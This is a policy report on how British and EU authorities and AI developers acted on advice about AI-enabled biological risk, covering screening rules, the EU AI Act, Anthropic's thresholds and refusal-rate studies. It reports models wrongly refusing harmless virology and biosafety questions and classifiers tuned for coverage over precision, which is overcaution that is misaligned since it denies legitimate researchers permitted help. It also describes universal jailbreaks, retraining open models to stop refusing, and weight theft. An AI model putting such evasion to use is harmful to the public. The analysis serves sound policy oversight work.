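AISI's claim about physical lab work is much harder to judge. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's statement that novices with an LLM "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". In Active Site's trial, a few novices completed the core tasks with AI, but slightly more did so without it. AISI's statement could therefore be true even if AI gave novices no uplift, and the headline claims more than the published evidence supports. AISI based the claim on internal studies and said it hoped to release more of the results.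 Until AISI publishes success rates for people with and without AI, the claim rates "cannot be tested". AISI also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a tool whose developer has published only part of the method. If they can, restricting access to the original tool will protect less than supporters of managed access hope. AISI built the test with SecureBio, which is direct evidence that a biosecurity organization has helped shape the institute's work.

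### Screening guidance, and who asked for it

The UK government published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The guidance covers the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, applies to everyone who buys or supplies them in the country, and mentions AI among the technologies that may increase the risk. It is voluntary, whereas the American framework tied screening to federal research money.

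The government said in its 2025 progress report that the science and technology department had published the guidance "on the recommendation of" its Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, whose members come from industry, universities and think tanks. This is unusually direct evidence that the government took advice, since few official documents credit an adviser so plainly.

The panel is not fully independent of the government, because its chairman, Lord Vallance, is a minister. The recommendation is also hard to trace to one organization. In February 2026 Vallance told Parliament that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) belonged to the panel, but he didn't say when it had joined (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics*, 2026). The panel added a second group of outside experts during the year to July 2026, so CLTR may have joined after the panel recommended the guidance.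 The United States had also published its framework six months earlier, which gave British officials a model to follow whatever the panel said.

Biosecurity specialists also had access to lawmakers. Piers Millett, who was setting up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, gave evidence to a UK parliamentary committee and said his organization would launch a screening tool the following week. His appearance alone doesn't show that he changed any member's mind.

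There is no public figure for how many suppliers follow the guidance. RAND Europe and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed suppliers about it, and the July 2026 progress report records that the government had assessed uptake but does not give the result. Even a published figure could overstate uptake, because suppliers that ignore voluntary guidance may also ignore a voluntary survey.

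The advice to publish guidance is rated "adopted" because the government published it, as the panel asked. The rating covers only publication, so it would stay the same even if half the suppliers ignored the guidance and a customer refused by one supplier could try another.

### Toward a British screening law

CLTR published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in Britain in December 2025 and presented it to the department and the panel the following month. The government had already listed compulsory rules as an option in July 2025, so its growing interest in compulsory screening cannot simply be credited to CLTR.

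CLTR may still have helped advance the idea of compulsory screening. In 2025 ministers said they would give the guidance legal force "if deemed necessary and appropriate". Vallance later told Parliament that the department agreed with CLTR that synthetic DNA and RNA were a core building block of the bioeconomy, but he didn't say whether it agreed that screening should be compulsory. In July 2026 ministers promised to decide within 12 months whether to give the guidance legal force. This stronger commitment also followed months of publicity about AI and biological weapons, so CLTR's influence is plausible but unproven.

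The economic argument for screening depends heavily on how likely an attack is, and forecasters disagree widely about that. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, cite a British analysis, probably CLTR's, which found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect similar results in the United States. Screening would still pay for itself if the benefits were only 29 percent of the estimate (1 ÷ 3.5), which is a reasonable margin for most policies. But the ratio reflects the analysts' assumptions about risk, so it would not persuade someone who thinks the risk is ten times lower.

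A change of government then put the timetable in doubt. Andy Burnham became prime minister soon after the 2026 progress report appeared, and disbanded the technology department, which had issued the guidance and run the panel. The policy seems to have survived. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, reported in August that ministers were considering new legislation. According to an unnamed source, one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious orders to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities with large collections of genetic data.

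These are reports of discussions, so the advice to require screening by law still counts as "not adopted". Britain would gain less from acting alone, because buyers can order from abroad. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American laboratories. If so, some British suppliers may face stricter checks under American rules before the British government has made a decision.

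### A new laboratory

On October 24, 2026, the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab has backing of up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures outside the lab.

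The remaining £200 million is mostly in kind. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The companies set their own prices, so these contributions may cost them much less than their stated value. The arrangement gives a public biosecurity project a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models worry biosecurity officials. This conflict of interest is limited because the laboratory will not test or license those models.

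The plan's resemblance to Gigi Gronvall's advice to spend more on vaccines and preparedness is no basis for giving her credit for it. She was commenting on American policy, and people have long recommended better vaccines.

### How the EU's AI Act reaches biology

The EU instead acted through a general AI law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The preamble gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as an example of such risk, including the ways AI could make weapons easier to develop.

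Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks and misuse, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

The Act does much less about biological design tools. A tool that works only with proteins or DNA isn't a general-purpose model, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. The EU has no equivalent of the lower threshold that President Biden's reporting rule set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If an agent based on a general-purpose model runs a design tool, the Act covers the model but probably not the tool.

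The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must treat four risks as systemic, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. That risk covers AI that makes a weapon much easier to obtain or much more harmful.

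For each such risk, a signatory must define risk levels in terms of what a model can do and decide in advance which levels are acceptable. It must then test the model, trying as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. It must generally also bring in qualified outside evaluators, except in cases such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards. It must also report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office before release.

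The requirement to draw out dangerous abilities addresses one complaint about company testing, but companies still choose their own thresholds. Chan and colleagues point out that developers and policymakers have no consistent way to separate the most dangerous biological capabilities from the rest, and the Code doesn't provide one. Officials could ask a company to justify a threshold like Anthropic's fivefold uplift, but the public might never learn the answer, because the full report goes to the AI Office.

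Until August 2, 2026, the Commission could not penalize a developer that ignored these duties. Since then it has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a case about biological risk, so it is not yet clear how strictly it will apply the rules.

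The two dangers in the EU's Code, easier access to weapons and greater harm from them, closely match the ones Sandbrink described in 2023. This doesn't show that the drafters took the language from Sandbrink, because it was in wide circulation. Biden's order of October 2023 had also referred to lowering barriers for non-experts, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating their Act.

The list of drafters is better evidence. The experts who led the work on the Code's safety chapter included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, where Righetti works, and Anka Reuel, who had written the skeptical review of biological risk with Peppin. Both the field and one of its critics were therefore directly involved in drafting the text, though the list does not show who proposed a particular clause.

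In 2024, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues called for decisions on which AI risks in biology mattered most and what counted as adequate testing. The EU has done part of this. It requires testing for biological risk and describes good methods, but it largely leaves the most important judgment to developers, who decide how much risk is too much.

### Screening in the proposed Biotech Act

The AI Act does not require anyone to screen DNA orders. The European Commission proposed to cover screening in a separate law, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), presented on December 16, 2025. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) describes it as a "must-pass" bill that includes gene synthesis screening. The main part of the Act is a proposed regulation, so once adopted it would apply in every member state without separate national laws.

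Screening is a small part of the proposed law. According to the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*, the proposal is meant to make European biotechnology more competitive and less dependent on other regions. The sector accounts for more than 900,000 jobs, about three-quarters of them in health. The European Commission (2026) said that it had acted quickly because the health sector's needs were urgent, and that it would publish its estimate of the Act's effects later. It published the estimate on May 26, 2026, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026).

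Screening has a better chance of becoming law when it is attached to a popular bill, but arguments about other subjects can then hold it up. When a committee of Austria's upper house discussed the Act on October 7, 2026, every party supported its general aims. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that members worried about bureaucracy, laboratory-grown meat, lower standards and the transfer of power to Brussels, but does not mention screening. The lack of controversy may help the screening provisions survive, but it also means few politicians have a strong reason to defend them if negotiators need to cut something.

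The Act was still a proposal at the time of that debate, and both national governments and the European Parliament have to agree to it. In June, health ministers settled their position on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms and organs, but they had held only a first debate on the Act itself, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Hospodářské noviny's *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy* reported that the Act was going through Parliament. With those negotiations still to come, the Act had little chance of becoming law by December 2026, so the advice to require screening is rated "not adopted" in the EU as well.

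British and EU officials have discussed aligning their screening policies. Britain could avoid giving suppliers two sets of rules by waiting for the EU's final text, but its timetable would then depend on a negotiation in which it has no vote.

### Verdicts

The advisory panel is a government body, but its recommendation qualifies because its members include think tanks. When several people gave the same advice, or its origin is unclear, the rating covers only what the government did.

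| Recommendation | Source | Act | Legal force | Rating and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: have a government body test leading models for biological risk | Several, 2023 | AI Security Institute | None. Developers take part voluntarily. | Adopted in part. High: testing is active, but the institute can't compel it or block a release. |
| UK: publish guidance on synthesis screening | Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel | October 2024 guidance | Voluntary | Adopted. High: the government credits the panel, though nobody has published how many suppliers comply. |
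| UK: require screening by law | Several, with an economic case from CLTR in December 2025 | Promise in July 2026 to decide within a year | None | Not adopted. High |
| EU: decide which AI risks in biology matter most and what counts as adequate testing | Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024 | AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding, with fines since August 2026. The Code is voluntary. | Adopted in part. Moderate: developers still set their own thresholds, and most design tools fall outside the Act. |
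| EU: require screening by law | Unclear | Biotech Act proposal, December 2025 | None until the EU adopts it | Not adopted. High |

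## What AI developers did with the advice on testing and safeguards

Governments have mostly left AI companies to decide how much biological risk is too much, so the organizations have addressed much of their advice to the companies. The main recommendations are to:

- test models for biological risk before release
- let outsiders do some of the testing
- set capability thresholds in advance, so that a worrying result triggers stronger safeguards
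- add classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and check who is asking
- leave hazardous material out of the training data
- protect model weights from theft
- keep the weights of the most dangerous models private
- publish the test results

At least some companies have acted on nearly all of these recommendations, but not necessarily because of the advice. Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, before RAND or OpenAI had published a controlled test. Several of the organizations also work for the companies they advise, so either could have influenced the other.

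### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. Until May 2025, the company released every model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protections against sophisticated non-state attackers.

The policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 for the second reason. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes planning trials, questioning by specialists and several virology tests, after which the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. When Anthropic announced the safeguards, it said that it had not determined that the model needed them, and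 that it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

The case for acting without proof depends on how the costs compare. Suppose p is the probability that an unprotected model leads to a catastrophe, L is the damage, e is the share of that damage the safeguards would prevent, and C is what the safeguards cost. They are worth having if:

p × e × L > C

If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half the damage, they pay for themselves when the probability of a catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. A trial of a few dozen or even a few hundred people could not show that the probability is lower than that. Anthropic also said it acted early so that it could test and improve the protections before it needed them.

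Companies could exploit this standard by not testing, since a company that runs no tests never gets a worrying result. "We could not rule it out" therefore protects the public only if the company's policy treats missing evidence as a reason to act, as Anthropic's did. The standard is also hard to relax once applied, because the written tests can no longer provide reassurance about the next model.

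OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks by itself. The company had forecast a month earlier that its models would reach its High level in biology. It treated the agent as High as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. *BioTIER*, a SecureBio study of how models refuse requests (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), reports that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction, but found that the model had reached an earlier "alert threshold" and added safeguards.

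| Date | Model | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help to people with a basic scientific education. |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High without definitive evidence. |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind found it below the critical level but at the alert threshold. |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". |
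| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic treated it as able to help with known weapons, but not as a substitute for the experts needed to develop new ones. |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic reached the same two conclusions. |

Anthropic's stated reason for the first of these decisions was doubt about what a model could do. For the fourth, it cited evidence from testing, but Transformer quotes the company as "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

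### What the safeguards cover

Anthropic designed the classifiers in its ASL-3 safeguards to stop a model from guiding someone through a long series of steps toward a weapon, rather than to block every isolated fact that a textbook would contain. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly get past a model's safeguards. It pays outsiders to find them, monitors use of the model for signs of them, and trains new classifiers on what it learns.

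Anthropic protects the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents these controls and the classifiers as parts of one standard, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

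Outsiders can't easily check a developer's security controls, but they can test whether its models refuse dangerous questions. Marshall and colleagues put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. They thought models should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them, and answer the other 144. Refusal rates on the 398 ranged from 5.6 percent to 96.4 percent, and eight Claude models refused more than 90 percent. Anthropic's less capable models refused far less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 41.1 percent, which fits the company's policy of applying its strongest protections to its most capable models.

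Safeguards can also change after release. When SecureBio tested four models again in July 2026, weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its answers to harmless questions had hardly changed. Over the same period, the refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. An official who reads a developer's report from release day may therefore be relying on safeguards that the developer has since changed.

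SecureBio asked each question directly, in English, without follow-up questions or jailbreaks, so these rates don't show how well a model would resist a determined attacker. It also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one dangerous topic, which SecureBio has not named. SecureBio worked with RAND, CLTR and others in the field to list what models should refuse. That list is partly a matter of opinion, so a developer could score badly because its safeguards failed or because it disagreed with the list.

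### Mythos 5 and a reworded threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses both against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

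Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, while admitting that it was hard to be fully confident. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The model was weak at generating original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes, but it could probably speed up a team of experts working on a new weapon and improve their chances. Anthropic thought it might already match world-class specialists in a few areas.

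The strongest sign that AI might make up for a lack of specialist training came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a defense against an invented crop disease. Only three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders thought the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

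Anthropic took this to mean that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair used the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. With only three pairs on each side, one unusually good partner could also have changed the ranking. The figure for time saved is the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

Whether a model meets a threshold depends on the threshold's wording as well as the evidence. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, records that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version is based on whether the model can replace world-leading specialists throughout the work. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

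The change looks like more than that. A model that materially improves the chances of a well-funded expert team would probably help a moderately funded one too, so Mythos 5 might have crossed the earlier threshold, as ConductAtlas describes it. ConductAtlas found the new wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out the month before Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to keep Mythos 5 below the threshold, but anyone comparing Anthropic's findings over time needs to know that the test changed.

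The rewording may have made little difference in practice, because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. New classifiers block Fable 5 from advanced biological research, and in Anthropic's own apps they pass such requests to an older Opus model. Vetted scientists can apply to use Mythos 5's biological abilities. Protection against theft is a more serious gap. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which mainly targets attackers without state backing, and acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the unprotected model. States are also the attackers best placed to use help with new weapons.

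### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already loosened some of its commitments. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company's May 2025 policy contained no public definition of ASL-4, even though Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. According to Transformer, Anthropic still hadn't officially defined ASL-4 safeguards in February 2026.

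That month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. This change has some advantages, since a yes-or-no threshold can make a small difference in a score look decisive, as happened when Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.03 of one. Anthropic also began publishing regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together.

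The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones will lead development, and the public may be no safer. But competition is the main reason a company would release a model too early, so the new condition removes the promise to pause when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

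The rewrite removed a reason to expect Anthropic to stop if a future model becomes too capable for its safeguards, but it has not so far weakened protections in biology. Fable 5, released after the rewrite, had more biological safeguards than any earlier Claude model.

### How the developers compare

Most developers of the leading closed models now pay or allow outsiders to test for biological risk, though the developers choose which tests to commission. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself. For Mythos 5, it brought in biological defense specialists at Deloitte and worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on tests of sequence design. Deloitte is continuing work that Gryphon Scientific began for Anthropic in 2023. Long experience helps a tester notice how models have changed, but it also means that much of the expert judgment about Claude has come from one group.

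Amazon went further than most developers by publishing its methods. It tested a model before release in a study with Nemesys Insights, and Gupta and colleagues report that the findings influenced its decisions about safeguards and deployment. They also observe that developers share the idea of thresholds but define and test them very differently.

The refusal rates in this table come from BioTIER, and the information about outside testers comes from the companies, SecureBio and AISI.

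| Developer | Outside testers | Refusal of dangerous questions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deloitte, SecureBio, AISI | 95% (Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026) | Test scores and uplift trials, without detailed grading rules |
| OpenAI | SecureBio, AISI, and Gryphon for its 2024 trial | 52% (GPT-5.5, July 2026) | Test scores and a full account of its 2024 trial |
| Google DeepMind | SecureBio, AISI | 74% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026) | Reports comparing models with its thresholds |
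| Meta | SecureBio, AISI | Below 30% (Llama 3.3, an older open model) | Few figures on biological risk |
| xAI | SecureBio | 68% (Grok 4.20, July 2026) | Some benchmark scores |
| Open-weight developers | Nemesys Insights for Reflection AI; little public evidence for most others | 6% to 47% | Varies widely; Reflection AI published a small trial |

The table separates closed models from open ones more reliably than it ranks the closed ones. Anthropic's lead in refusals is large and held steady between the two tests, but the order of the next three changed within weeks. The column on published results needs the most caution, because a long report can still omit what a reader needs. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met all the criteria of the STREAM reporting standard.

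### Legitimate researchers and wrong refusals

Safeguards that block attackers will sometimes block scientists too. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its classifiers might occasionally interfere with legitimate questions. It accepted more interference with Fable 5, saying that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner and would make the classifiers more accurate later. When a harmless biology question triggers the classifier, app users still get an answer from the older Opus model, but developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a substitute.

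The same SecureBio study also measured how often models refused harmless questions. Most models answered more than 98 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the dangerous questions than any other model, answering only about 14 of 398, but it also wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless ones, for an answer rate of 76.3 percent. In the May test, GPT-5.5 answered about 130 dangerous questions and wrongly refused at most about three harmless ones.

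SecureBio deliberately wrote many of the harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. Claude's wrong refusals were concentrated in those subjects, so these figures don't mean that Sonnet 4.6 would turn away a quarter of all biologists. But people who work on vaccines, outbreaks and laboratory safety ask about those subjects, so wrong refusals probably affect public health researchers more than other scientists. Marshall and colleagues say they still need to find out how much wrong refusals harm the people affected.

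They propose sorting biological knowledge into tiers. Models would withhold the most dangerous material from nearly everyone, give verified scientists access to ordinary dual-use research, and answer everything else freely. This would address the main complaint about Claude, but it depends on checking users well. Scientists can share passwords, impostors can forge credentials, and someone with a real university post may still intend harm.

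Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove the most dangerous tier from training data, so that a model has less to reveal if its other safeguards fail. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, would go much further. He told Transformer that developers should leave out the microbiology of infectious disease altogether, and that losing some usefulness for research was probably worth it. His version would give more protection but make models less helpful to people trying to stop outbreaks. The narrower version seems the better starting point, though nobody has shown how much safer it would make a leading chatbot. The example of Evo 2 also suggests that retraining can restore some of what developers leave out.

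### The case for open models

Safeguards that work on a company's own computers do little once anyone can download the model and retrain it not to refuse, as happened with Llama 2. Developers of open models point to benefits that restriction would sacrifice: outside researchers can examine an open model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to an AI company. They also argue that restriction would leave a few companies to decide which scientific questions AI may answer.

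Their most relevant argument for biology is that one more open model adds little risk if dangerous information is already available from search engines or older models. The skeptical review by Peppin and colleagues gives this argument some support for the models of 2024. Reflection AI's trial, which compared Beam with another open model, is based on the same idea.

SecureBio's results support part of this argument. The least restrictive of the 52 models answered 95.2 percent of the dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5 percent. Another permissive release therefore makes almost no difference to whether a user can find a model that will answer. But BioTIER didn't measure whether the answers were right. A more capable model could give better answers to the same questions, and Marshall and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best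 closed ones by only about four months.

Comparing each new model only with the last one released sets no limit on the total risk. If every open model helps attackers slightly more than its predecessor, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as the total keeps rising. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the increase. Developers also can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, so there is good reason to ask for stronger evidence before an open release than before a closed one.

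Some developers of open models take precautions. Reflection AI says its model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones, averaged over many kinds of harm. But in the company's separate test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused only 65 percent, so the overall figure overstates its caution about biology.

### Verdicts

Many people gave most of this advice, so these ratings cover only what the companies did.

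| Recommendation | Rating | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for biological risk before release | Adopted in part | High. The leading closed developers do, but many open developers have published little or nothing. |
| Use outside testers | Adopted in part | High. Outside testing is common among the largest companies, but they choose the testers and run many of the tests themselves. |
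| Set capability thresholds in advance | Adopted in part | High. Several companies have them and have acted on them, but the definitions differ and Anthropic has reworded one. |
| Add classifiers and check users | Adopted in part | High. Refusal rates vary enormously, and Anthropic's program for vetted biologists is new. |
| Remove the most dangerous knowledge from training data | Adopted in part | Low. Evo 2's developers did something similar, but chatbot developers publish few details of what they leave out. |
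| Protect model weights from theft | Adopted in part | Moderate. Anthropic has strengthened its security but admits that a state might still succeed. |
| Keep the weights of the most dangerous models private | Not adopted | Moderate. Open developers continue to release models that outscore virologists, though people disagree about which models are too dangerous. |
| Publish test results | Adopted in part | High. Most large developers publish something, but no report in the STREAM review met the full standard. |
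| Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Adopted then reversed | Moderate. Anthropic made this pledge and dropped it in February 2026, but its origin in outside advice is unclear. |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2. We class this conclusion as a reassurance, and we score it because Deloitte's specialists took part in the testing. We rate it "cannot be tested", with moderate confidence, because outsiders can't use the unprotected model and no published trial has compared teams developing something new with and without it.
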